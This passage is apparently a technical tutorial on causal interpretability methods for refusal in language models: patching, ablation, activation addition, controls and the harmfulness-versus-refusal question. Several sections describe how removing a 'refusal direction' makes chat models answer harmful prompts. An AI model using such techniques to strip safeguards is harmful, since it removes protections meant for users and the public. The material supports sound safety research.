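The result also depends on which words the researcher replaces. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", patching found at most one of the three main heads that copy the name. When they changed the first two names instead, almost every version of the method found all three.

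The choice of measure can hide or exaggerate effects. Adding 2 to a token's logit relative to the alternatives raises its probability from 50% to 88%, but from 1% to only 7%. In the name task, the original answer had a probability of only 3% on the altered prompt, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 percentage points. This concealed a head that works against the correct answer. If a model almost never refuses a harmless prompt, measuring probability would similarly hide a component that suppresses refusal.

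Logit differences avoid this problem, but they can rise when a patch merely damages the model. Suppose the recipient's logits are 2 for the refusal token and 8 for the answering token, a difference of −6. A damaging patch might lower the second logit to 4. The difference then rises to −2, which scores 0.4 if the donor's difference is 4, even though the refusal token's logit hasn't changed. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two logits separately and trying several measures.

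Copying activations token by token requires prompts whose positions correspond. Chu and colleagues used pairs of equal length. In unmatched prompts, only the template tokens that follow the request line up. *reward-lens* (2026), a tool for studying models that score responses, cuts the donor's activations to the recipient's length and copies the positions they share. Before the two texts first differ, the activations are identical, so patching them has no effect. After that point, the tool may put the activation for a verb where the recipient has a comma, and the mismatch itself could change the output.

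Patching several layers at once can also make an effect look more concentrated than it is. Zhang and Nanda patched groups of three, five and ten neighbouring MLP layers and found peak effects 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the layers' separate effects. The layers may together perform a computation that none performs alone, or patching them together may block altered information that would otherwise pass between them. A strong result for a group of layers therefore doesn't locate refusal in the layer at its centre.

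### A direction that works only when patched

A researcher who suspects that refusal depends on a single direction may patch only that direction, leaving the rest of the activation alone. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the patched activation is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{recipient}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{donor}} - v \cdot h_{\text{recipient}})\,v.$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching a subspace of a model's activations can change its output through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

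An activation can differ between harmful and harmless prompts without affecting refusal. Suppose a two-number activation is (4, 0) on a harmful prompt and (0, 0) on a harmless one. Later layers don't use the first number, and they add twice the second to the refusal score. The second number is always 0, so the activation adds nothing to the score, and copying all of it from the harmful run to the harmless run leaves the score unchanged.

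Now suppose we patch along the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The donor extends 2.83 along $v$ and the recipient 0, so the patched activation is (2, 2). The second number is now 2, and the refusal score rises by 4. Both natural activations lie on the horizontal axis, but the patch moves the recipient diagonally off that axis until it extends as far along $v$ as the donor does.

The diagonal combines a disconnected direction, which differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output, with a dormant direction, which could affect the output but doesn't vary between the prompts. Patching either direction alone doesn't change the output, but patching the combination turns a difference along the disconnected direction into a change along the dormant one.

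Makelov and colleagues found a real example in GPT-2 small's name task. They used an algorithm to search one MLP layer for a direction that would make the model choose the wrong name. Patching that direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the layer's entire activation increased that preference by 8%. The MLP's hidden activation has 3,072 dimensions but its output has only 768, so at least 2,304 of the hidden dimensions are disconnected from the output. When the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction, the effect fell to 13.5%. For a direction in the residual stream, the effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

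Refusal directions computed as a difference in means are less vulnerable to this problem than directions chosen for their effect, because the two sets of prompts have the same average along a dormant direction, so their difference has no component there. The difference vector may still contain disconnected components, which add to its length but have no effect.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who helped develop the search method, accept the mathematics but reject the word "illusion". They argue that such directions reflect how a network's representations fit together, and that the test for illusions can also reject genuine directions.

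Their example is a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is $x$. The third value carries the signal by design, and patching it from 1 to 5 changes the output from 1 to 5. When Wu and colleagues keep only the part of the third value's direction that the output layer uses, patching raises the output from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full change, so the test makes a genuine direction look illusory.

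This result depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. If it is rescaled to length 1, the output is 5 and the genuine direction passes the test, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the problem worse. The illusory combination of the first two values also passes. This network's output depends on only one direction, and patching along that direction always reproduces the donor's output, so the example is too simple to show whether the test works. This supports some of Wu and colleagues' doubts about the test, but not for the reason they give.

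They also object to the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that a fall in probability from 50.5% to 50.25% would reduce the logit difference by about 50%. But GPT-2 small favoured the correct name by odds of about 33 to 1 on average. Reducing the logit difference by 46.7% would bring those odds to roughly 6 or 7 to 1, a substantial change even if it rarely reverses the choice.

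The two groups disagree partly because they are asking different questions. A dormant route is a real finding about what a researcher can make a network do, but successful patching along a direction is not enough to show how the model normally refuses. The whole-layer result is more relevant to normal refusal, because swapping everything the layer computed did not produce the effect that patching along the chosen direction did.

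### Activations outside the model's normal range

The diagonal patch worked by creating an activation that no prompt produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that replacing part of an activation commonly does this. Suppose a model's activations all lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre. The paper proves that, with enough such patches, some patched activation must fall outside the original shape, for almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

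They also examined three common methods in real models, including one that shifts activations along a difference in means. All three produced activations that were further from natural ones than natural ones were from each other. Copying a component's whole activation from another prompt avoids this at the patched site, because the model produced that activation naturally. But the other activations in the patched run come from a different prompt, so the next layer may receive a combination that never occurs naturally.

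Grant and colleagues do not conclude that such experiments are invalid, because an unnatural activation doesn't undermine most claims if it differs from natural ones only in ways that later layers ignore. It is a problem if it activates a hidden pathway and either produces the expected behaviour for the wrong reason or causes changes that the experiment doesn't measure.

One way to check whether general disruption explains an intervention's effect is to compare the size of the disturbance with the size of the effect. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) measured how far its interventions moved activations in Gemma 3 from their usual values, using natural variation across 3,000 trials as a benchmark. Interventions at the token position of interest and at the next one caused similar shifts but had markedly different effects on the model's stated confidence, so general disruption is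 an unlikely explanation. The interventions could still have activated a dormant pathway that is available only at the position of interest. The paper's claim to have ruled out out-of-range artefacts is therefore strongest for damage that would affect both positions alike.

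## Ablation and activation addition as tests of necessity and sufficiency

Activation patching needs a suitable donor for every prompt. Ablation tests more broadly what the model does without the component. The network still needs some value in the component's place, so the researcher has to choose one, and the measured effect depends on that choice. Activation addition leaves the component in place and adds a chosen vector, to see whether the model refuses more often.

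### What to put in the component's place

| Method | What the researcher does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Zero ablation** | Sets the component's output to zero | What if the component adds nothing? |
| **Mean ablation** | Sets the output to its average over a set of prompts | What if the output no longer varies between prompts? |
| **Resampling ablation** | Sets the output to its value on a randomly chosen prompt | What if the output varies as usual but has nothing to do with this prompt? |
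| **Directional ablation** | Sets an activation's extent along one direction to zero and keeps the rest | What if later layers can't read anything along this direction? |
| **Activation addition** | Adds the same vector to every activation | Can more of this vector make the model refuse? |

Suppose that M is 6 on every harmful prompt and 2 on every harmless one, that half of the prompts are harmful, and that the model refuses whenever the score M − 3 is above zero. It then refuses every harmful prompt and no harmless one. On the harmful prompts, ablating M can end every refusal or none:

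| Value in place of M | Score | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| **6 (no ablation)** | 3 | 100% |
| **0 (zero ablation)** | −3 | 0% |
| **2 (mean over harmless prompts)** | −1 | 0% |
| **4 (mean over all prompts)** | 1 | 100% |
| **6 (mean over harmful prompts)** | 3 | 100% |
| **6 or 2 (value from a random prompt)** | 3 or −1 | 50% |

A researcher who replaced M with its mean over all prompts would conclude that M isn't necessary for refusal, although M alone determines whether the model refuses. The same ablation makes the model refuse every harmless prompt, which a test on only harmful prompts would miss. Zero ablation correctly shows that M is necessary, but it lowers the score by 2 points more than ablation with the mean over harmless prompts does, because it sets M to a value that no prompt produces.

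Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, note that a replacement value deletes the information a component carried about the prompt, but may also "spoof" later layers by supplying false information, as when the overall mean makes a harmless prompt look harmful. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that best preserves the model's usual output. In GPT-2 small's name task, for the median component, this constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as the mean. Most of the damage measured by the standard methods was therefore due to spoofing. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives one reason zero ablation does worst. All components share one residual stream, so zeroing even an irrelevant one can give later components unfamiliar input. *How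 Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also treats zero as arbitrary and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation as a check.

When the best constant is used in refusal research, the test set must include prompts that the model answers. If the set contains only refused prompts, the best constant in the example is 6, which changes nothing.

Directional ablation involves the same choice. For a direction $\hat{r}$ of length 1, a general formula is

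$$h' = h - (\hat{r} \cdot h)\,\hat{r} + c\,\hat{r}.$$

Setting $c = 0$ gives directional ablation. Setting $c$ to the average projection onto $\hat{r}$ gives mean ablation of the direction, and taking $c$ from another prompt gives the single-direction patch described earlier.

Activation addition uses $h' = h + \alpha r$, where $\alpha$ is the dose. It shifts every prompt by the same amount, so no single dose suits them all. In the example, subtracting 4 from M gives harmful prompts the ordinary harmless value of 2, but it moves harmless prompts to −2, which never occurs naturally. Arditi and colleagues saw a similar problem in Llama-3 8B. Subtracting the refusal direction reduced refusals about as much as ablating it, but subtraction raised the model's prediction error on its own harmless answers from 0.195 to 0.441, while ablation raised it only to 0.213.

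### Was the refusal direction necessary, sufficient and a mediator?

In the 2024 experiment on 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, Arditi and colleagues computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless training prompts at every layer and template token. They then used 32 validation prompts of each kind to pick the vector whose removal reduced refusal most, among those that also caused refusal when added and had little effect on harmless prompts when removed.

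Arditi and colleagues then removed the chosen direction at every layer and token position while the model responded to 100 new harmful prompts. This greatly reduced refusals. In a second test, they added the vector at one layer and every token position on 100 new harmless prompts, which greatly increased refusals. They concluded that the direction was "both necessary and sufficient for refusal".

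The removed direction can fairly be called necessary for most refusals in the test, but not for every refusal or in every setting. After ablation, Llama-2 models withheld harmful answers much more often with their default system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request) than without it, so some other influence on their responses evidently remained. In Qwen models, the system prompt made little difference.

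"Sufficient" means that adding the vector caused refusal while the rest of the model processed a harmless prompt. The strength of this effect varied a lot between models. The average log-odds of a refusal opening on the validation prompts after addition were 7.7 in Llama-3 8B (odds of more than 2,000 to 1) and 0.13 in Llama-3 70B (close to even odds).

"Mediated" is the hardest of the three claims to assess. Harmful prompts raise activations along the direction, and removing the direction reduces refusal, so both links exist. But measuring an indirect effect requires setting the activation along the direction to its value on a comparable harmless prompt, and Arditi and colleagues set it to zero. Their plot for Gemma 7B suggests that zero is a reasonable substitute in that model, since removing the direction moved the harmful activations towards the harmless ones. They didn't estimate what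 share of a prompt's effect passes through the direction.

They checked for side effects. Removing the direction changed scores on most general benchmarks by less than a point on average, although Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points on school maths problems. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, so the drop may reflect lost caution rather than general damage. Llama-3 8B could still write a standard refusal sentence when asked, so the removal hadn't simply blocked those words. They did not report a comparison with random directions.

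They also acknowledge that the direction's meaning "remains unclear". They call it the "refusal direction" because of what it does, and say it could represent harm or danger, or have no simple interpretation.

### Eleven directions that all cause refusal

Joad and colleagues repeated the procedure with 11 kinds of request that a model should decline or query. Some raise safety concerns, such as requests for help with crimes. Others are incomplete, ask for something the model can't do, or treat the model as a person. The directions for different kinds of request typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 in Gemma-2-9B, and a few were nearly at right angles.

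At a high dose, each of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should decline and at least 93% of the harmless ones. Nearly any direction causes refusal at such a dose, so results at lower doses are more informative. At one intermediate dose, refusals of harmless prompts ranged from 38% to 82% depending on the direction. But the directions perform similarly when compared at doses that cause the same rate of refusal on harmless prompts. Four of them, at different doses, made Gemma refuse about 65% of harmless prompts, and at those doses all four made it refuse 95% to 100% of the prompts it should decline. There were exceptions in other models. In Qwen-7B, the direction for incomplete requests left both refusal rates close to their starting point of 50%.

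Removing a single direction from Gemma turned at most 4% of its refusals into answers for ten of the 11 directions, and 14% for the other. Most of these directions were therefore sufficient for refusal but not necessary.

The 11 directions could belong to 11 mechanisms, but one shared direction would produce the same pattern. Suppose that refusal depends only on a direction $s$, and that a researcher's vector $v$ has cosine similarity $k$ with it. Adding a dose $\alpha$ of $v$ adds $k\alpha$ along $s$, so a poorly aligned vector still works if the dose is high enough. Ablating $v$ leaves a fraction $1 - k^2$ of the activation along $s$. With $k = 0.5$, doubling the dose makes up for the misalignment when adding $v$, but ablating $v$ removes only a quarter of the activation along $s$. Consistent with this account, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person needed twice the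 dose of the crime direction to reach the same rate of refusal on harmless prompts.

Successful addition therefore says almost nothing about uniqueness, since several effective directions may share a single cause.

The refusals that remain after a direction is removed are better evidence. Joad and colleagues removed a single safety-derived direction and tested Gemma on prompts it had originally refused, 47 from each category. Gemma refused none of the requests for help with crimes but still refused 34% to 45% of the requests in the four non-safety categories. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B, the rate for non-safety categories was mostly between 28% and 49%, though it was 11% and 15% for incomplete requests. So some non-safety refusals depend on something this direction doesn't capture, which could be a separate cause or part of a shared one.

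However, the division between safety refusals and other refusals isn't clean. Llama still refused 43% of the prompts in one safety category. The results for Llama and Qwen are also harder to interpret because the test prompts were chosen based on Gemma's refusals, and the other two models may not have refused them all to begin with.

Joad and colleagues also report that removing a direction built from a mixture of all 11 kinds suppressed most refusals, which they take as a sign of a shared core. But according to the appendix, the figures in their main comparison came from other selections of prompts, and the mixture itself had a considerably weaker average effect. They say they used these interventions to test whether the directions are relevant to refusal, not to establish causal mediation.

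### Removing the direction one layer at a time

Removing a direction everywhere in a model can't show where the model uses it. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) removed the refusal direction from one layer at a time in five models that accept spoken requests. Each model connects a speech-processing front end to a text model, and Foo and Lee wanted to know which part carries the direction.

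They measured a refusal margin, which is how much more the model prefers to open its reply with words such as "Sorry" than with words such as "Sure". For each site in Qwen2.5-Omni, they computed a direction from spoken harmful and harmless prompts, then removed it and measured the margin on 238 harmful prompts from four held-out categories of harm. Without the removal, the margin on these prompts was 6.85.

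| Where they removed the direction | Change in refusal margin |
|---|---|
| **Output of the speech front end** | −0.01 |
| **Layer 8** | −0.10 |
| **Layer 14** | −2.51 |
| **Layer 16** | −7.10 |
| **Layer 17** | −9.19 |
| **Layer 20** | −5.43 |
| **Layers 8 to 15 together** | −6.01 |

The margin clearly depends on the direction in the middle and later layers of the text model. Foo and Lee say that this doesn't show where the model computes refusal. For example, ten layers might each write 1 point along the direction, with later layers reading the total. Removing the direction after the second layer would then take away 2 points, and removing it after the eighth would take away 8, although every layer wrote the same amount. Once later layers have turned the direction into a preference for refusal words, removing it matters less. A peak at layer 17 could therefore mark the point where the model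 has written most of the signal but not yet used it.

Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a large causal effect. At layer 8, the extent of an activation along the direction separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, yet removing it changed the margin by about one seventieth as much as at layer 16. Foo and Lee suggest that later layers may have restored the margin. The joint removal doesn't establish this, because it included layer 15, which has a large effect by itself. Later layers might also have written the same signal even without the removal at layer 8. Repeating the joint removal without layer 15 would be a better test.

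They also ran a rescue test at layer 16. They measured how far each prompt's last-token activation extended along the direction, removed the direction, then restored that value along it at every token position. This recovered 95% of the lost margin, compared with 0% when they restored a value along a random direction. The rescue shows that the margin fell because this value was removed, not because of a side effect of the procedure. It provides less evidence about the normal mechanism, since it returns the last token's activation almost to its original state.

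The size of the effect is less certain than its position. The harmful prompts were ordinary commands, while the harmless ones came from templates. When Foo and Lee recomputed the direction using more natural harmless prompts, the change at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79. As a control, they removed directions computed from two sets of harmless prompts. Removing these directions changed the margin by 0.47 on average and by up to 1.89, so a change of 1.79 is weak evidence of an effect specific to harm. For this reason, they call the direction "refusal-linked".

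The model may still use the audio at the speech front end, even though the effect there is tiny. In a small test on 16 clips, setting the front end's whole output to zero changed the margin by −4.7. The information could be spread over many directions, or be in a form that a difference in means doesn't capture.

A large change in the margin doesn't always change what the model writes, either. Removal shifted the margin by 5.6 to 7.7 points in Qwen2.5-Omni, Voxtral and Ultravox, and by 6.0 in DeSTA. Many written refusals became answers in Qwen2.5-Omni and Voxtral, but few did in Ultravox and none did in DeSTA. The reason may be that the shift was larger than the model's usual margin in Qwen2.5-Omni and Voxtral, but smaller in the other two. Foo and Lee caution that the shifts and the usual margins come from separate runs.

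### When removing a real cause changes little

Redundancy can hide a cause, as in the either-head model, where removing one head leaves the other to produce the refusal. In self-repair, by contrast, a later component changes its output in response to the removal and makes up for part of the loss.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model that was recalling facts. They measured how much each layer's output directly added to the score of the most likely next word, and how far that score fell when they ablated the layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller than the direct contribution, although they had expected it to be at least as large because ablation can also disrupt later layers.

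To find out why, they recorded every layer's contribution before and after each ablation. In their examples, replacing the output of one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading word's score, also lowered it less. Suppose the removed layer normally adds 4 points, a later attention layer adds 1, and an MLP subtracts 1, for a total of 4. After the ablation, the later attention layer adds 3 and the MLP subtracts nothing, for a total of 3. The score falls by only 1 point, although the removed layer normally adds 4.

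The model had these backups even though it was trained without dropout, a method that switches off parts of a network at random and might seem to explain them. The compensation was usually partial, and the study didn't concern refusal. But Joad and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Prakash and colleagues that found refusal features which stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed.

A researcher who suspects self-repair can compare later components' outputs with and without the ablation, as McGrath and colleagues did. The researcher can also hold those components at their usual outputs during the ablation so that they can't compensate. Ablating the suspected backup along with the original component tests for both redundancy and self-repair.

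A null result can also come from a poor choice of site, replacement value or measure. Eftekharizadeh therefore treats a null result only as "not established". Such a result shows that one intervention, at one place and strength, did not change one outcome.

### When an intervention works for the wrong reason

An intervention that damages the model generally can look like evidence of necessity, because a model that writes nonsense produces no refusal phrases and a phrase search will count its responses as non-refusals. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) found that adding a vector at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B left the text coherent, but adding one at 1.5 times its natural size at layer 31 made every response degenerate.

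Milder changes can also mislead. Khindkar and Povarova removed features associated with questions about the model's own instructions, and the refusal rate on such questions, measured by phrase matching, fell from 100% to 35%. When a judge model classified the replies, formal refusals fell only from 65% to 40%, and most of the refusals that disappeared became evasive replies.

An intervention may also create unusual activations that activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use, as the diagonal patch did. Grant and colleagues call such cases "pernicious". *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that they are hard to tell from harmless ones because nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeeded for the right reason, so there are no known answers to test a detector against.

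A third possibility is that the intervention acts downstream of the decision. For example, raising the score of the word "I" would start many refusals without involving anything the model uses to judge a request. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared three vectors for making a model decline questions. One was trained to make refusal openings likely, one came from a sparse-autoencoder feature, and one came from a probe. The trained vector had the strongest effect for its size and the probe's had the weakest. A vector can therefore have a strong effect because it acts directly on the output, so its strength isn't evidence that the model normally decides that way. Arditi and colleagues guarded against this by excluding the last fifth of the layers.

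### Controls that separate these explanations

In activation addition, a researcher can use a random vector of the same length as the tested one as a control. Khindkar and Povarova switched on features associated with harmful requests and made Gemma refuse 8 of 50 harmless questions. Equally large changes to random features caused no refusals in 150 trials. The effect is small but specific to the features associated with harmful requests.

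Ablation needs more care because random directions are a weak control. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, as in Gemma-2-9B, a random direction typically accounts for about 1.7% of an activation's length, so removing it barely changes the activation. This weakens the evidence from the many reports that ablating random directions had no effect. Eftekharizadeh requires the tested direction and its control to make changes of comparable size. Directions computed from two sets of harmless prompts, as in the audio study, are also a stricter control than random ones.

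If an intervention reduces refusal but leaves scores on maths and general knowledge unchanged, general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. Other kinds of refusal provide an even closer comparison. When Khindkar and Povarova removed features associated with harmful requests, refusals of such requests fell from 100% to 55%, but the model still declined every question about its own instructions. They tested only 10 to 20 prompts in each category.

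A specific effect should usually grow steadily with the dose and appear before the text breaks down. Khindkar and Povarova added the harmful-request direction to prompts about the model's instructions, which the model already declined. As they increased the dose, safety wording rose from 2.6 matches per 100 words or word pieces to 4.0, 7.1, 9.5 and 10.4, while random vectors gave 1.1 to 2.2. Even random directions can have an effect at high doses. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, three random directions had no effect when they were shorter than the activation itself, but one of them removed some refusals at a larger size.

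If ablation stops refusal by removing information about the prompt, restoring each prompt's own value should bring refusal back, and substituting a value from a harmless prompt should not. If both restore refusal, then refusal depended on having some ordinary value there, not on the information in it.

Held-out prompts should be new and also differ in kind from the prompts that produced the vector. Foo and Lee reworded 47 of their spoken prompts and found 75% of the original effect, so shared wording can't explain all of the effect.

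None of these controls rules out a downstream control point. The word "I" would pass nearly all of them.

### Reading a results table

The table below comes from an invented study of a refusal direction $v$. The researchers computed it at one layer of a chat model, along with a second direction $w$ from a different set of refused prompts. They tested both on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts about new topics and gave the model a maths test under each condition.

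| Intervention | Refuses harmful | Refuses harmless | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 95% | 2% | 80% |
| **Remove $v$ at layer 8 only** | 94% | 2% | 80% |
| **Remove $v$ at every layer** | 20% | 1% | 79% |
| **Subtract random vectors of equal length at every layer** | 93% | 3% | 78% |
| **Remove $v$, restore each prompt's own value** | 95% | 2% | 80% |
| **Remove $v$, insert a harmless prompt's value** | 24% | 2% | 80% |
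| **Add half of $v$** | 97% | 30% | 79% |
| **Add $v$** | 99% | 85% | 74% |
| **Add twice $v$** | 60% | 55% | 9% |
| **Add a random vector as long as $v$** | 95% | 3% | 78% |
| **Add $w$** | 99% | 83% | 75% |
| **Remove $w$ at every layer** | 91% | 2% | 80% |
| **Remove $v$ and $w$ at every layer** | 4% | 1% | 78% |

Without intervention, the model refuses most harmful prompts and few harmless ones, so the refusal rate has room to fall on harmful prompts and rise on harmless ones.

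Removing $v$ at layer 8 has almost no effect, but this doesn't show that layer 8 is irrelevant. The model may not yet have written much along $v$, or later layers may write it again.

Removing $v$ at every layer cuts the refusal rate on harmful prompts by 75 percentage points, so most of these refusals depend on $v$. The model still refuses a fifth of the prompts, so $v$ is not strictly necessary for refusal.

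Subtracting random vectors of the same length causes a drop of only 2 points, and the maths score barely changes in either case. General damage to the model therefore can't explain the larger drop.

Restoring each prompt's own value brings refusals back to 95%, so nothing else in the procedure caused the drop in refusals. Inserting a value from a harmless prompt leaves refusals at 24%. Refusal therefore depends on the particular value that harmful prompts produce, and zero was a fair replacement for that value.

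Adding half of $v$ raises the refusal rate on harmless prompts to 30%, and adding the full vector raises it to 85%. Refusals increase with the amount added, so $v$ can cause refusal. The maths score has begun to fall at full strength, so the refusals at half strength are less likely to come from general damage to the model.

At twice $v$, the maths score drops to 9% and both refusal rates fall. The model is probably producing nonsense, so its refusal rates mean little.

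The random vector leaves refusals of harmless prompts at 3%, so the length of $v$ doesn't explain its effect.

Adding $w$ causes refusal almost as well as adding $v$, so $v$ is not the only direction that can cause it. Removing $w$ reduces refusal by only 4 points, so a researcher who ran only that test might dismiss $w$.

Removing both directions suggests a different role for $w$, because removing it after $v$ lowers refusals from 20% to 4%. The two may be redundant causes, $w$ may compensate for the loss of $v$ (self-repair), or each vector may capture part of one shared direction. The researchers could first measure the angle between the vectors, then check whether activations along $w$ rise when $v$ is removed, as they would in self-repair.

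## Does the difference reflect harmfulness or refusal?

When a chat model refuses to explain how to make a bomb, at least three things may happen inside it. It may represent the request as harmful, select refusal over an answer, and make an opening such as "I'm sorry" more likely. All three may occur for refused harmful prompts and none for answered harmless ones, so the difference in mean activations between the two groups could reflect any one of them or a mixture. Arditi and colleagues left this question open, calling the meaning of their refusal direction unclear. The distinction matters for monitoring because a direction that tracks harmfulness could flag dangerous requests that the model answers, which a direction that tracks the wording of refusals would miss.

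### Four graphs and what they predict

Let P be the prompt, H the model's recognition of harm, D its decision to refuse, and R the refusal itself. Researchers have proposed or assumed versions of these graphs:

```
One signal:    P ──> S ──> R

Chain:         P ──> H ──> D ──> R

Two routes:    P ──> H ──> D ──> R
               │           ^
               └───────────┘

Bystander:     P ──> D ──> R
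               │
               └───> H
```

In the one-signal graph, recognising harm and deciding to refuse are the same activity, S. In the chain they are separate, but the decision depends only on H. In the two-routes graph, other features of the prompt, such as an alarming word or a reassuring frame, can also affect the decision. In the bystander graph, the model recognises harm, but this recognition does not affect the decision.

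Suppose that a model asked whether a request is harmful answers from H (or from S, if there is only one signal). The graphs then make different predictions:

| Graph | Harmful prompts the model answered | Raise H on a harmless prompt | Raise D on a harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One signal** | S is low | Refuses, calls it harmful | Refuses, calls it harmful |
| **Chain** | H and D are both low | Refuses, calls it harmful | Refuses, calls it harmless |
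| **Two routes** | H can be high while D is low | Refuses, calls it harmful | Refuses, calls it harmless |
| **Bystander** | H can be high while D is low | Answers, calls it harmful | Refuses, calls it harmless |

The pattern is reversed for harmless prompts that the model refused. S is high in the one-signal graph, H and D are both high in the chain, and in the other two graphs H can be low while D is high.

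Recorded activations from the four groups can therefore be evidence against the one-signal graph and the chain, but they can't distinguish the two-route graph from the bystander graph. Distinguishing those two requires changing H and checking whether the model refuses.

No column in the table separates the decision to refuse from the wording of the refusal. If D works by making refusal words likely, then raising D has the same effects there as directly raising the probability of those words.

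### Activations at two token positions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and most clearly at different tokens. They compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the chat template that follows it. They chose these positions because models refused less when the template tokens were missing, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens.

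At each position they found the centre of the harmful-refused activations and the centre of the harmless-complied ones. They then checked which centre the other two groups were closer to, as Zhao and colleagues show on their project page:

| Group | Closer to, at the last instruction token | Closer to, at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful-complied** | Harmful-refused | Harmless-complied |
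| **Harmless-refused** | Harmless-complied | Harmful-refused |

Activations group by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by whether the model refuses at the end of the template. The design makes good use of the two groups that many studies discard.

But "closer" does not mean "the same as". Suppose, as before, that the average activation in a group is $\alpha H + \beta R$, where H and R are now the prompt's harm label and the outcome. On the line from the harmless-complied centre to the harmful-refused centre, harmful-complied prompts lie a fraction

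$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

of the way along. With $\alpha = 6$ and $\beta = 4$ they are 60% of the way, so they are closer to the harmful-refused centre although 40% of the difference follows refusal. Swapping the two values reverses the grouping. Both positions could therefore hold a mixture, in different proportions.

Zhao and colleagues also raise the objection that activations at the template token might still reflect the model's judgement of harm, if the model misjudged the harmful prompts it answered and the harmless ones it refused. The activations at the instruction token count against this, unless the model revises its judgement between the two positions.

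The instruction token differs from prompt to prompt, since one request may end with a question mark and another with a noun. If the harmful requests in a dataset tend to end differently from the harmless ones, whether or not the model refuses them, the activations could group by harmfulness because of the final token, even if the model does not detect harm. Comparing only prompts that end in the same token would rule this out.

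Karne's harm readings, also taken at the last token of the request, fit the pattern less well. If a reading of 0 is the harmless average, the readings for harmful requests that Gemma answered were only 31% to 40% of the way from that average to the readings for refused ones, which would put them closer to the harmless prompts. Karne's set included indirectly worded requests, whereas Zhao and colleagues used plain ones for this analysis, but the percentage was no higher for Karne's bluntly worded requests.

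### Are the two directions different?

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the instruction token and a refusal direction at the template token. Their conference slides report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2. This is weak evidence that the directions represent two concepts, because a model might store the same information along different directions at an ordinary word and at a template token.

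The similarity also depends on the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computed both directions in Llama-3.1-8B from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, changing only the token position. The directions were closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly at right angles in late layers. A researcher who looked at only one layer might therefore report one signal at layer 12 or two at layer 27. Because the prompts came from two unrelated collections, both directions could also include differences in topic and phrasing.

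Comparing stages of training also helps to tell harm from refusal, because a model begins to recognise harm from ordinary text and developers teach it to refuse later. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, an exploratory report on a family of open models, found that harm directions from late in pretraining had modest effects when added to the finished chat model, while those from later training stages had much larger effects. Reblitz-Richardson found that the refusal direction in the finished OLMo-3 had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its counterpart in the pretrained model. Some recognition of harm therefore seems to develop before most of the refusal mechanism. Zhao and colleagues report that further training that made models accept harmful requests barely changed their harm readings. Refusal can therefore change while the harm reading stays much the same, which is inconsistent with the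 one-signal graph.

### The reply-inversion test

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to harmless requests made Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models refuse them. This counts against the bystander graph, in which raising H would not affect refusal, but it doesn't show that the two directions do different things. The harmfulness direction could be another refusal direction, like the 11 directions that all caused refusal in Gemma.

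To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao and colleagues built a task in which recognising harm and using refusal words lead to opposite answers. They described a user's request to the model and asked it to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it could not. "No" resembles the start of a refusal, but here it means that the request is harmless.

| Request | Ordinary answer | After changing harmfulness | After adding refusal |
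|---|---|---|---|
| **Make a cake** | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| **Make a bomb** | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The table shows the results from the slides. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

A vector that only made refusal words more likely could not produce the harmfulness direction's results. It would make the model refuse ordinary requests, but it would also favour "No" in this task. General damage to the model is also an unlikely explanation, because two vectors that both cause refusal had opposite effects on the answer. The test therefore supports a distinction between H and whatever the refusal direction changes.

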